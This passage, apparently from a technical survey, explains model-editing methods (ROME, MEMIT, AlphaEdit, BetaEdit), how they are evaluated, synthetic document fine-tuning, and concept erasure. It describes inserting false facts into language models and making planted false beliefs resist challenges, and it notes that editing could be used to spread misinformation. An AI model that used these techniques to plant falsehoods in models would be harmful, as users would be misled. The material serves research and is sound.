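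If this account is right, changing one of the middle MLPs should change a fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). An MLP has two weight matrices, and the second turns the neuron activations into the output. ROME treats this second matrix as the associative memory. A key is the whole list of neuron activations rather than one neuron's key vector, so a single fact can involve many neurons.

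To obtain *k*∗ for the Space Needle, the program runs the model on short texts that begin with different random words and end with "Space Needle". It then averages the neuron activations at the last token of the name. For GPT-2 XL, it uses the activations at layer 18, the centre of the MLP effect. It estimates *C* from 100,000 activation lists that the model produces while processing Wikipedia articles.

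Choosing *v*∗ is harder, because there is no picture to copy a value from. Suppose the editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. The program uses gradient descent to find a vector *z* that produces this answer when it replaces the MLP's output at the last token of the subject. It minimises

average of −log P(Paris | prompt, with *z*) + a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a"

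The search averages over the random beginnings so that the vector works in different contexts. The penalty helps prevent what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, in which the model starts to describe the subject as another kind of thing. Without it, the model might stop describing the Space Needle as a tower. The weights change only after the search ends, when the formula writes the pair into the matrix. The whole edit takes about two seconds. Because gradient descent looks for any vector that produces the answer, researchers dispute whether a successful edit shows where the model stored the old fact.

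### The CounterFact test

Earlier tests of model editing made damage hard to see because they checked unrelated facts chosen at random, and an edit is more likely to affect facts about similar subjects. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements for editing methods to insert. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two rewordings of the statement and ten prompts about other institutions that really are in Ankara, such as the Turkish Historical Society.

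Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the original prompt. Generalisation is the same share on the rewordings. Specificity is the share of prompts about the neighbouring subjects for which the true answer is still more probable than the inserted one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. These were the results for GPT-2 XL in 2022, in per cent:

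| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND (a second network predicts the weight changes) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Every method in the table could insert the false statement, but all except ROME either failed on many rewordings or also gave the new answer for neighbouring subjects. ROME largely avoided both problems. However, each score only compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model whose probabilities have become random would still score about 50 on all three. A score near 50 can therefore mean that the model is broken.

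After ROME edited a model to make medicine the physicist Pierre Curie's field, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, a mistake it had also made before the edit. The same edit made with MEND changed Millikan's field to medicine too. Fifteen volunteers compared text generated after edits with ROME and with the limited form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the inserted fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

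ROME worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, in line with the tracing results. The researchers also fine-tuned the attention weights in a late layer to teach the model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model repeated the new fact when given the original prompt but did not use it in other contexts. After a ROME edit, it did use the fact in other contexts, for example by placing the tower opposite St. Peter's Basilica.

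ROME was a test of the hypothesis, not a practical way to maintain a model. It changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle." ROME's creators also warned that others could use it to add misinformation to a model.

### Thousands of facts at once

ROME is designed to edit a single fact, and it fails quickly when applied repeatedly. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it worked well for 10 edits but was already getting worse at 32. After 10,000 edits, all three CounterFact scores were between 50.2 and 50.4, as one would expect from a broken model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports these figures and introduces MEMIT, a successor to ROME that inserts thousands of facts together.

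MEMIT no longer requires each new pair to hold exactly. It minimises the sum of the errors on the old pairs and the new ones. Let *K*₁ contain the new keys, and let *R* contain the gaps between the new values and what the layer returns now. The change to the matrix is then

*Δ* = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where *C*₀ is the statistic for the old keys, multiplied by a number that sets how much the old pairs count. Some methods for erasing concepts from image generators solve a similar problem. With only one new pair, *Δ* points in the same direction as ROME's update but is smaller. In the 2×2 example, with *C*₀ = *C*, the key (1, 0) would return (0.6, 0.4) instead of (0, 1). That is only 40% of the way to the new value, but the drift on the other two keys falls from 1 to 0.16. This trade-off also appeared in the experiments. With few edits, ROME did better on rewordings and slightly worse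 on specificity, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its exact constraint.

MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers. Causal tracing had pointed to a range of MLPs, and each adds its output to the same running total, so each can supply part of a new fact. In GPT-J the range is layers 3 to 8. The program first finds the state that layer 8 should have at the subject's last token for the model to give the new answer. It then edits the layers in order. The edit to layer 3 is meant to supply one sixth of the difference between the current state and the desired one. Because this edit changes the inputs to later layers, the program runs the model again before editing layer 4 to supply one fifth of the remaining difference. The fraction is a quarter for layer 5, and so on until layer 8, which has to supply all that is left. If every edit supplied exactly its intended share, each layer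 would contribute a sixth of the total.

With 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 for efficacy, 88.6 for generalisation and 73.7 for specificity, down from 83.5 before the edits. Fine-tuning reached 99.4 for efficacy, but specificity fell to 46.9 and the model could no longer write fluent text. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours, mostly because the 2022 program computed the desired state for one fact at a time. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT as the representative method of its kind.

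### Projecting edits away from old knowledge

A developer keeping a model up to date gets new facts over time, not all 10,000 at once, so each batch changes a matrix that earlier batches have already changed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied 2,000 edits to GPT-J in sequence with MEMIT and found that specificity declined continuously.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is meant to prevent this by reducing the disturbance to old keys to zero, whereas ROME and MEMIT only keep it small. Suppose the layer in the small example had a third input that is zero for all stored keys, so that they are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). If the new key is (1, 0, 1), an editor can store its value by changing only the weights attached to the third input. The old keys don't use those weights, so their answers stay the same. Such unused directions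 form the null space of the old keys.

In a real layer, the unused directions are mixtures of many neurons. AlphaEdit finds them by splitting *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, the statistic for the old keys, into perpendicular directions, each with a number (its eigenvalue) that measures how much the old keys use it. It keeps the directions whose number is close to zero and builds a matrix *P* that removes everything else from a vector. For a sequence of edits, the two updates are

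MEMIT: *Δ* = *RK*₁ᵀ(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ + *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ)⁻¹

AlphaEdit: *Δ* = *RK*₁ᵀ*P*(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹

Here *K*ₚ contains the keys of earlier edits, which both updates try to protect, and *I* is the identity matrix, which keeps the change from growing too large. The update with *P* omits the term for the old knowledge, *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, because *P* is supposed to make it unnecessary. The program needs to compute *P* only once, and Fang and colleagues could add the projection to existing methods with one line of code.

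AlphaEdit was tested on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. It scored 98.9 for efficacy, 94.2 for generalisation and 67.9 for specificity, compared with 65.7, 64.7 and 51.6 for MEMIT. This is a large improvement, but specificity was 89.5 before the edits, so many answers about neighbouring subjects still changed.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same three scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, all three had fallen to between 49 and 50. Two of their four models had partly or almost fully recovered by 10,000 edits, but they could not tell whether the recovery was real. The method also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the running total. This may explain the failure on Gemma 2, because the method's equations are written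 for an output that is added unchanged.

### Why the projection leaks

In the 2×2 example, the matrix *C* has eigenvalues 3 and 1. Neither is zero, so the stored keys use every direction, and an exact projection would block every edit. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that the same is usually true of real layers. AlphaEdit avoids this problem by treating small eigenvalues as zero. The stored keys still use those directions a little, so each edit slightly disturbs the old knowledge. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3, this disturbance kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's.

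BetaEdit keeps the projection but puts the missing term for old knowledge back into the update. It also recomputes *P* about every 1,000 edits, with the keys of earlier edits included, so that new facts also avoid the directions of recent ones. Liu and colleagues prove that, for edits that do not conflict with one another, protecting earlier edits in the update also keeps the total change to the weights smaller. This helps explain why the protection preserves a model's general abilities as well as the edited facts.

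BetaEdit, MEMIT and AlphaEdit were compared on 10,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time. An edit counted as successful only if the new answer was the model's most probable output. BetaEdit succeeded on 73.2% of edits in Llama 3 and 78.5% in Qwen3, a model with 4 billion weights. MEMIT and AlphaEdit scored zero on both models. In GPT-J the gap was small, with BetaEdit at 86.0% and AlphaEdit at 82.6%. Even with BetaEdit, correct answers about neighbouring subjects fell from 21.8% to 10.2% in Llama 3 and from 14.0% to 3.8% in Qwen3.

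*LOKI* (2026) doesn't need a sample of old keys because it uses the null space of the model's own weights. It also chooses which layer to change for each edit. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) addresses the related problem of merging edits that several people have made separately.

These methods still depend on ROME's choice of key. CounterFact mostly gives each edit its own subject, so the keys are usually well separated. But if a developer changes one person's employer, home city and job title, the three edits have nearly the same key and interfere with each other. Taking the key from the last word of the prompt does not solve this, because many prompts end in a common word such as "is". When Liu and colleagues tried it, all three models they tested had broken down by 2,000 edits.

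## What a successful edit shows and what it leaves unchanged

Later experiments largely contradicted two conclusions that ROME's success had suggested. The first was that if causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, it also shows where to edit that fact. The second was that if an edited model answers that the Space Needle is in Paris, the new location will affect its other answers as a real fact would.

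### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, tracing effects were largest in the middle layers and edits worked best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the link also holds for single facts. If it does, an edit to layer 5 should work better for a fact that depends mostly on layer 5 than for one that depends mostly on layer 17.

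They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one by restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. Then they used ROME to insert a false answer, trying nine different layers for each fact. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (*p*_after − *p*_before) / (1 − *p*_before)

Here *p* is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

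For many facts, the largest tracing effect lay outside layers 4 to 9 (3 to 8 counting from zero), the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit in GPT-J. ROME's average score was still 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was weak and slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

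ROME works almost perfectly at every layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects the gap between that layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But for scores on reworded prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, and tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points. Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection when they looked only at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Their conclusion also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second collection of facts, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero.

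### Fact Forcing

Inserting a false answer may be too different from tracing a true one. To test this, Hase and colleagues designed edits that resemble tracing more closely. For example, given the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the usual edit makes the model answer "Sweden". Other versions make the true answer, "Spain", less or more probable. In the version called Fact Forcing, the researchers add noise to the university's name, as in causal tracing, and the edit must make the model answer "Spain" despite the noise. The input and the desired answer are therefore the same as in tracing.

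Fact Forcing produced the strongest link. Adding the tracing effect raised the explained variation from 69.7% to 72.4% when the researchers fine-tuned one layer, and from 63.4% to 66.6% when they fine-tuned five. With ROME and MEMIT, tracing added less than one point. The link has little practical value because users don't need a model to recognise a university from a scrambled name. When the task was to erase a fact, where knowing its location should help most, tracing added at most 0.3 points with any method.

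Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. A strong enough addition from layer 17, for example, could outweigh a fact that the model normally retrieves in layer 6. Many layers could hold a given fact, even if only some of them do.

A successful edit may not show where a model stores a fact. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes how researchers may conclude that one place in a model encodes the Eiffel Tower because editing it makes the model act as though the tower is in Rome. But the editing method ROME succeeds at nearly every layer, so its success at layer 6 is weak evidence that the fact was there. Tracing measures where information about a fact is present during a normal run, but a successful edit shows only that a change at that place can alter the answer.

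### Where localisation still helps

Tracing can be a useful guide to a model as a whole even if it fails for individual facts. Meng and colleagues used it to identify the last token of the subject, where ROME works best.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used a corrected version of ROME to try edits at every layer of three models. Editing all facts at one fixed layer worked nearly as well as editing each fact at its own best layer. For CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, 98.7% of edits succeeded at the fixed layer and 100% at the best layer for each fact. For a collection of biographies, the rates were 82.6% and 89.0%, while the layer chosen by tracing reached only 68.9%.

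The same study compared three ways to choose the layer for a set of question-and-answer edits. The scores combine success, rewordings, specificity and use of the new fact in reasoning, in per cent:

| Model | Random layers | Causal tracing | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 63.5 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 83.1 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion weights) | 70.9 | 75.1 | 78.2 |

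The gradient method calculates how each layer's weights would have to change to affect the old answer and how they would have to change to affect the new one, then picks the layer where the two changes overlap most. Tracing was better than chance in all three models, although the random baseline averaged only three layers. The gradient method, which is designed around the edit itself, was better than tracing for choosing a layer.

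Results from other work are similarly mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that tracing placed the Space Needle's city at layer 18 for one wording and layer 14 for another. For the Eiffel Tower, three wordings gave layers 12, 16 and 20. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In one model, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98. In another it was 0.33, because edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated. By contrast, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits were generally better and more specific in places with larger tracing effects.

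Developers of editing methods still use tracing to choose a range of layers for each model. *Moir* (2026) did this for six models and found that the tracing peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) chose layers separately for each input. Doing this instead of tracing raised the success rate from 95.2% to 96.0% but lowered generalisation from 93.3% to 91.1%.

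A different way of locating facts may help more. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish the layers that look up a fact from the later components that turn it into an answer. Tracing measures effects on the answer, so it may favour the later components. To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and picked the MLPs where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They fine-tuned only those MLPs to change the sport the model associates with 16 or 64 athletes.

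The difference appeared in multiple-choice questions about the athletes, a format not used for the edit. Models edited in the lookup layers chose the new sport at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than models edited elsewhere. Edits in the lookup layers were also harder to undo by retraining. But the advantage was small when the task was to change all players of one sport to golf. Because these edits used fine-tuning, the result does not show that ROME would benefit in the same way.

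After the tracing-based edits, the models had learned to answer with the athletes' new sports, but probes could still decode the original sports almost perfectly from the early layers. An edit can therefore change a model's answer without removing the old information.

### Five questions about the Space Needle

If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, some of its other answers have to change and others have to stay the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the necessary changes ripple effects. Their test, RippleEdits, uses 4,000 edits. Of these, 2,000 are facts recently added to the database Wikidata, 1,000 are false facts about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 are false facts about popular subjects. Hand-written rules generate the questions. For example, if an edit gives someone a new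 sibling, the sibling must also have that person as a sibling.

The test favors the editing methods. It includes only edits that succeeded on the original prompt, and only questions for which the model already had the necessary knowledge. The model writes up to 20 tokens, and its reply counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in them.

The table applies this idea to the Space Needle. The last column gives ROME's average score in GPT-2 XL on questions of the same general type, in per cent:

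| Question | Before the edit | After a consistent change | ROME on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is the Space Needle in? | United States | France | 26.5 |
| In which city is the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair? | Seattle | Paris | 37.7 |
| Which tower is Seattle's best-known landmark? | Space Needle | Another tower, or none | No score |
| When did the Space Needle open? | 1962 | 1962 | 37.6 |
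| Which city is Pike Place Market in? | Seattle | Seattle | 75.4 |

The score for Pike Place Market comes from CounterFact, which only compares the probabilities of two answers. The others come from RippleEdits.

To answer the country question, the model must combine the tower's new city with what it has learned about Paris. ROME searches for a value that produces "Paris", but it doesn't require that value to make "France" probable when someone asks about the country.

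The question about the 1962 World's Fair describes the tower without naming it, so it lacks the token that ROME derives its key from. The model may still identify the tower, but if it does so after the edited layer, the edit can have little effect.

A ROME edit does not cover the landmark question, which reverses the edited fact. The model will therefore probably still name the Space Needle as a Seattle landmark while also placing it in Paris.

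The edit should not change unrelated facts about the subject, such as the opening year, and the result here is perhaps the most worrying. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL still got right only 37.6% of the such facts it had answered correctly before. CounterFact did not detect this damage because its specificity test covers neighbouring subjects, such as Pike Place Market, but not other properties of the edited subject.

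Average accuracy was between 38% and 66% across the models and three editing methods that Cohen and colleagues tested. These averages include questions that use another name for the subject, which the edited models nearly always answered correctly. The models had particular trouble with the implications of edits to well-known subjects, which have more facts connected to them. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical implications for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. ROME did better in larger models, though the largest of these had only 20 billion weights.

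Cohen and colleagues examined 200 cases in which a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL failed to spread. The model gave the old answer in only 27% of these cases, avoided answering in 31%, and wrote something wrong or unrelated in 42%.

Another approach leaves the weights alone and starts the prompt with the new fact, in the form "Imagine that ...". This scored 29 points higher than ROME in LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, and more than 10 points higher in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion. These models could therefore work out many of the fact's consequences when it was in the prompt, but fewer when ROME had edited it into the weights.

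Part of the difficulty is that a false fact rarely determines what else would be true. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is unclear whether Seattle still hosted the 1962 World's Fair and whether the fair had a tower. CounterFact's edits leave such questions open. Real updates, such as a footballer's new team, usually have clearer consequences.

### Letting the model finish its answer

Even the edited fact looks less reliable when the model has to write a normal reply. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering tests. They edited each model only on questions it had answered incorrectly, which is closer to how a developer would use editing. With Llama 2, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of these answers, compared with success rates of about 96% on the usual tests of editing.

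The average covers large differences between methods. A form of fine-tuning corrected 61.1%, ROME 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, but GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, corrected only 1.2%.

Most of the gap came from how researchers had measured success. Suppose the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model writes "Wilhelm Maria". Many tests use teacher forcing, which replaces "Maria" with "Conrad" before the model predicts the next token, so one mistake cannot lead to another. These tests also stop the model once its answer is as long as the correct one and give credit for each matching token.

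Yang and colleagues removed these aids step by step on 3,000 questions in Llama 3. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the scores are in per cent:

| Test condition | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, fixed length, credit for each token | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 |
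| The edited model decides when to stop | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 |
| The prompt includes task instructions | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

For ROME and MEMIT, teacher forcing made only a modest difference on these questions. Scores dropped much more when the models could keep writing after the answer. One model kept repeating Röntgen's name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, correctly answered "April 1st" but then added that it ended at noon on April 2nd.

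A low score in this test therefore does not always mean that the edit failed to insert the answer. Sometimes the model gives the new answer but spoils it by continuing to write. Both are failures for a user, but they need different remedies. Editing a better-chosen layer might help when the answer is missing, while a model that cannot stop may need training on complete replies. The instructions in the last row helped the models stop and recovered part of the lost score.

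### A thousand edits in sequence

The results so far come from models with a single edit, but a developer who corrects mistakes as users report them has to edit the same model repeatedly. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one at a time to Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3, then tested each model on all the edited questions with realistic replies.

ROME's success rate fell to 0.1% in all three models, and MEMIT's was never above 0.2%. Fine-tuning still got between 22.9% and 53.1% of the edited answers right, but it preserved at most 20.4% of unrelated answers. GRACE preserved all the unrelated answers but got only about 2% of the edited ones right.

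To see how the damage builds up, the researchers used MEMIT to make five batches of 20 edits to Llama 3, retesting every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch initially worked well, but its success rate fell sharply as later batches changed the same weights. New edits also became less effective. With 1,000 edits, MEMIT did best when it made them all at once, which is consistent with its good results on large batches. But no combination of method and batch size that the researchers tried reached a 30% success rate.

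Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit or BetaEdit. BetaEdit's results on long sequences show that complete collapse is avoidable, but they are based on whether the new answer was the most probable output, not on whether a full reply was correct.

### Training on documents about the fact

Instead of calculating an edit, researchers can train the model on many texts that present the new fact as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with AlphaEdit and with prompting. The researchers inserted 24 false claims, one at a time, into Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. The claims ranged from plausible news to a law of gravity that contradicts basic physics.

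For each claim, the researchers first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. This description answers many questions that a single false sentence leaves open. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They call the method synthetic document fine-tuning.

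One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. A model could repeat the number just by memorising this sentence, so Slocum and colleagues asked it for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

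AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often inserting one detail or consequence of a claim without making the rest consistent. Prompting worked well on the indirect questions, in line with the results of Cohen and colleagues, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. After document training, the model usually used the claim in indirect tasks and kept to it under pressure. In a smaller test with Qwen3, letting the model reason longer about the claim made little difference.

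Document training worked less well when a claim was obviously false. After training on the false law of gravity, the model used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about it. So even after extensive training, a claim can guide a model's answers in one setting but not in another.

The researchers also applied standard probes to activations. These probes classified most claims inserted by prompting or document training as true, but not the most implausible ones. The researchers then trained stricter probes on Llama 3.1, a smaller model with 8 billion weights, to separate inserted falsehoods from true statements. These detected most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

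The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which changes simple links between a subject and an object. Slocum and colleagues had to split each story into single sentences and force them into that format. One sentence, about the narrow margin by which a Kansas abortion amendment had passed, has no short subject like "Space Needle". The longer the subject phrase, the more unrelated information enters the key. Giving AlphaEdit more versions of each sentence did not consistently improve the results.

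The size of the weight change does not seem to be the main problem. Document training normally used rank-64 adapters, which are small additions to the weight matrices. Reducing the rank to one, as in a ROME edit, lowered performance, but training for ten passes over the documents instead of one restored it. The comparison with ROME is not strict, because adapters usually change many matrices and ROME changes only one. Still, the result suggests the variety of the training texts matters more than the rank of the update. Texts about ovens, recipes and bakery safety train the model to use the new temperature in each of those settings.

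Generating such varied documents is expensive. The set for one claim contained about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 with the model the team mostly used. Training on the documents also made the model bring up the inserted topic too often, even in replies to distantly related questions. Mixing in ordinary web pages and tagging the synthetic documents each reduced this, but neither eliminated it.

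### What "directly" can mean

Model editing applies interpretability findings only indirectly. The form of ROME's edits comes from research on MLPs, and the token position and range of layers it targets come from tracing many facts. But the trace of a particular fact is almost no help in predicting how well an edit of that fact will work.

ROME also writes the desired answer directly into the weights, without training the model on texts about its consequences. This makes it fast but also explains many of its failures. The calculation for the Space Needle edit does not include France, the World's Fair or the opening year. An editor who cares about answers about these has to include them in the edit or the training documents, and test them afterwards.

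## Erasing a concept from representations and from image generators

After Guo and colleagues edited a model to associate certain athletes with different sports, probes could in some cases still recover the original sports from its early layers. This is not a problem if the goal is only to change the model's answer. Concept erasure has a stricter aim: to make a concept unavailable. Researchers use "erasure" for results that vary widely in strength.

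Linear erasure means that no linear classifier can predict the concept from a model's activations better than by guessing. Output erasure means that ordinary prompts no longer make the model produce the concept. Permanent erasure means that no method can bring the concept back except teaching it to the model again from scratch. A proof can establish linear erasure for a given set of activations, and an experiment can confirm output erasure for a given set of prompts. Permanent erasure is much harder to establish, because when one method fails to recover the concept, another might still succeed.

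### Projecting a concept out

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) wanted to remove gender from word vectors, lists of numbers that each represent a single word. A hiring program that uses such vectors could otherwise take gender into account without anyone intending it.

Their method starts by training a linear classifier to predict gender. The classifier computes a weighted sum *w* · *x* of the numbers in a vector *x* and decides by its size. The next step removes the part of every vector that lies along *w*:

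*x*′ = *x* − *w* (*w* · *x*) / (*w* · *w*)

Now *w* · *x*′ is zero for every word, so this classifier can only guess. Other directions may still predict gender to some extent, so the researchers train a new classifier on the changed vectors, project again, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing. This is called iterative null-space projection, because the vectors whose dot product with *w* is zero form the null space of *w*.

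Here is an example with grammatical gender. The two activations for each French noun are made up:

| Noun | Gender | Original | After one projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| livre | masculine | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| mur | masculine | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| table | feminine | (2, 3) | (2.5, 2.5) | (3, 3) |
| lune | feminine | (−4, −3) | (−3.5, −3.5) | (−3, −3) |

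At first, the difference between the two activations is 1 for masculine nouns and −1 for feminine ones, and the classifier with the widest margin uses this difference. The first projection reduces the difference to zero for all four nouns. But the masculine nouns now average (0.5, 0.5) and the feminine ones (−0.5, −0.5), so a new linear classifier can still do better than guessing. A second projection removes the only remaining direction and leaves every noun at (0, 0), which erases gender along with all other information about the words.

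Real vectors have far more than two dimensions, so they can still hold information after many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on vectors for common English words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased words from female-biased ones fell from 100% to 49.3%, so the linear erasure had succeeded. But a small neural network trained on the same projected vectors still reached 85.0%, so most of the information was still available to a slightly more powerful classifier.

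Many of the rounds may also be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only the direction between the average male and average female vectors. This single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds had, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

### Why equal averages defeat every linear classifier

Nora Belrose and colleagues explained why the averages matter so much in *LEACE* (2023), whose title is short for least-squares concept erasure. Let *Z* be 1 for feminine nouns and 0 for masculine ones, and let *X_i* be the *i*-th activation. They proved that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when

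Cov(*X_i*, *Z*) = 0 for every *i*

This covariance equals P(*Z* = 1) × (E[*X_i* | *Z* = 1] − E[*X_i*]), so it is zero when feminine nouns have the same average activation as nouns overall. The masculine and feminine averages are then equal too.

The proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier gives a noun the score *b* + *w* · *x*, so its average score for a gender is its score at that gender's average position. The usual losses for training classifiers are convex, so the average loss for each gender is at least as high as if every noun of that gender received the gender's average score. If both genders have the same average position, they also have the same average score, and a constant guess that gives every noun this score would do at least as well as the original classifier.

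Many changes to the activations would satisfy the condition, including setting them all to zero. LEACE picks the linear one that moves the activations least. For a label with two values, its formula reduces to

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *s* × [*s*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)] / [*s*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*s*]

where *μ* is the average of the activations, *Σ* is their covariance matrix, and *s* lists each activation's covariance with the label. Like ROME's update, this is the solution to a least-squares problem with a constraint, and the inverse matrix again accounts for correlations among the inputs.

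In the example, the masculine nouns average (1, 0) and the feminine ones (−1, 0), so *s* points along the first activation. The rows of *Σ* are (6, 5) and (5, 5), so the formula replaces the first activation with the second. This moves every noun a distance of 1, and both genders then average (0, 0). Setting the first activation to zero would also equalise the averages, but the mean squared distance moved would be 6 instead of 1.

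A nonlinear classifier can still recover gender from the last column of the table, because the feminine nouns lie far from the centre and the masculine ones close to it. The rule "feminine if the first activation is above 2 or below −2" classifies all four nouns correctly, and two neurons can compute it. The later layers of a language model contain thousands of neurons, so the model itself may still be able to use the concept after linear erasure at one layer.

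The theorem covers a classifier's average loss, not its number of correct answers, so a linear rule can still get most answers right. For example, with a hand-picked cutoff, the rule "feminine if the first activation is above 2" gets three of the four nouns right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a similar warning about AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks one group above another. Even when two groups have equal averages, a linear score can rank them better than chance.

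Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, using the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google. After erasure, linear classifiers could no longer predict a person's gender, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap in the profession classifier's performance between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased activations. This may be because erasure equalises the average activations for women and men over all the biographies, but the averages among nurses or surgeons alone can still differ.

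*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifiers in the iterative method with neural networks to try to strengthen the protection. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier and also keep the other information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, activations could contain a concept in encrypted form, and an editor who could not decode it could not remove it selectively.

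### Training an image generator against its own guidance

Output erasure has mostly developed in text-to-image diffusion models. At each step from random noise to finished picture, the network predicts the noise in the current picture *x_t*, and the program removes a little of it. The network can make this prediction with a prompt *c* or without one, and image generators usually exaggerate the difference between the two predictions:

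guided prediction = *ε*(*x_t*) + *α* [*ε*(*x_t*, *c*) − *ε*(*x_t*)]

When *α* is above 1, this pushes the picture further towards the prompt. The part in brackets, called the guidance signal, contains what the model has learned about how a picture should change to match the prompt.

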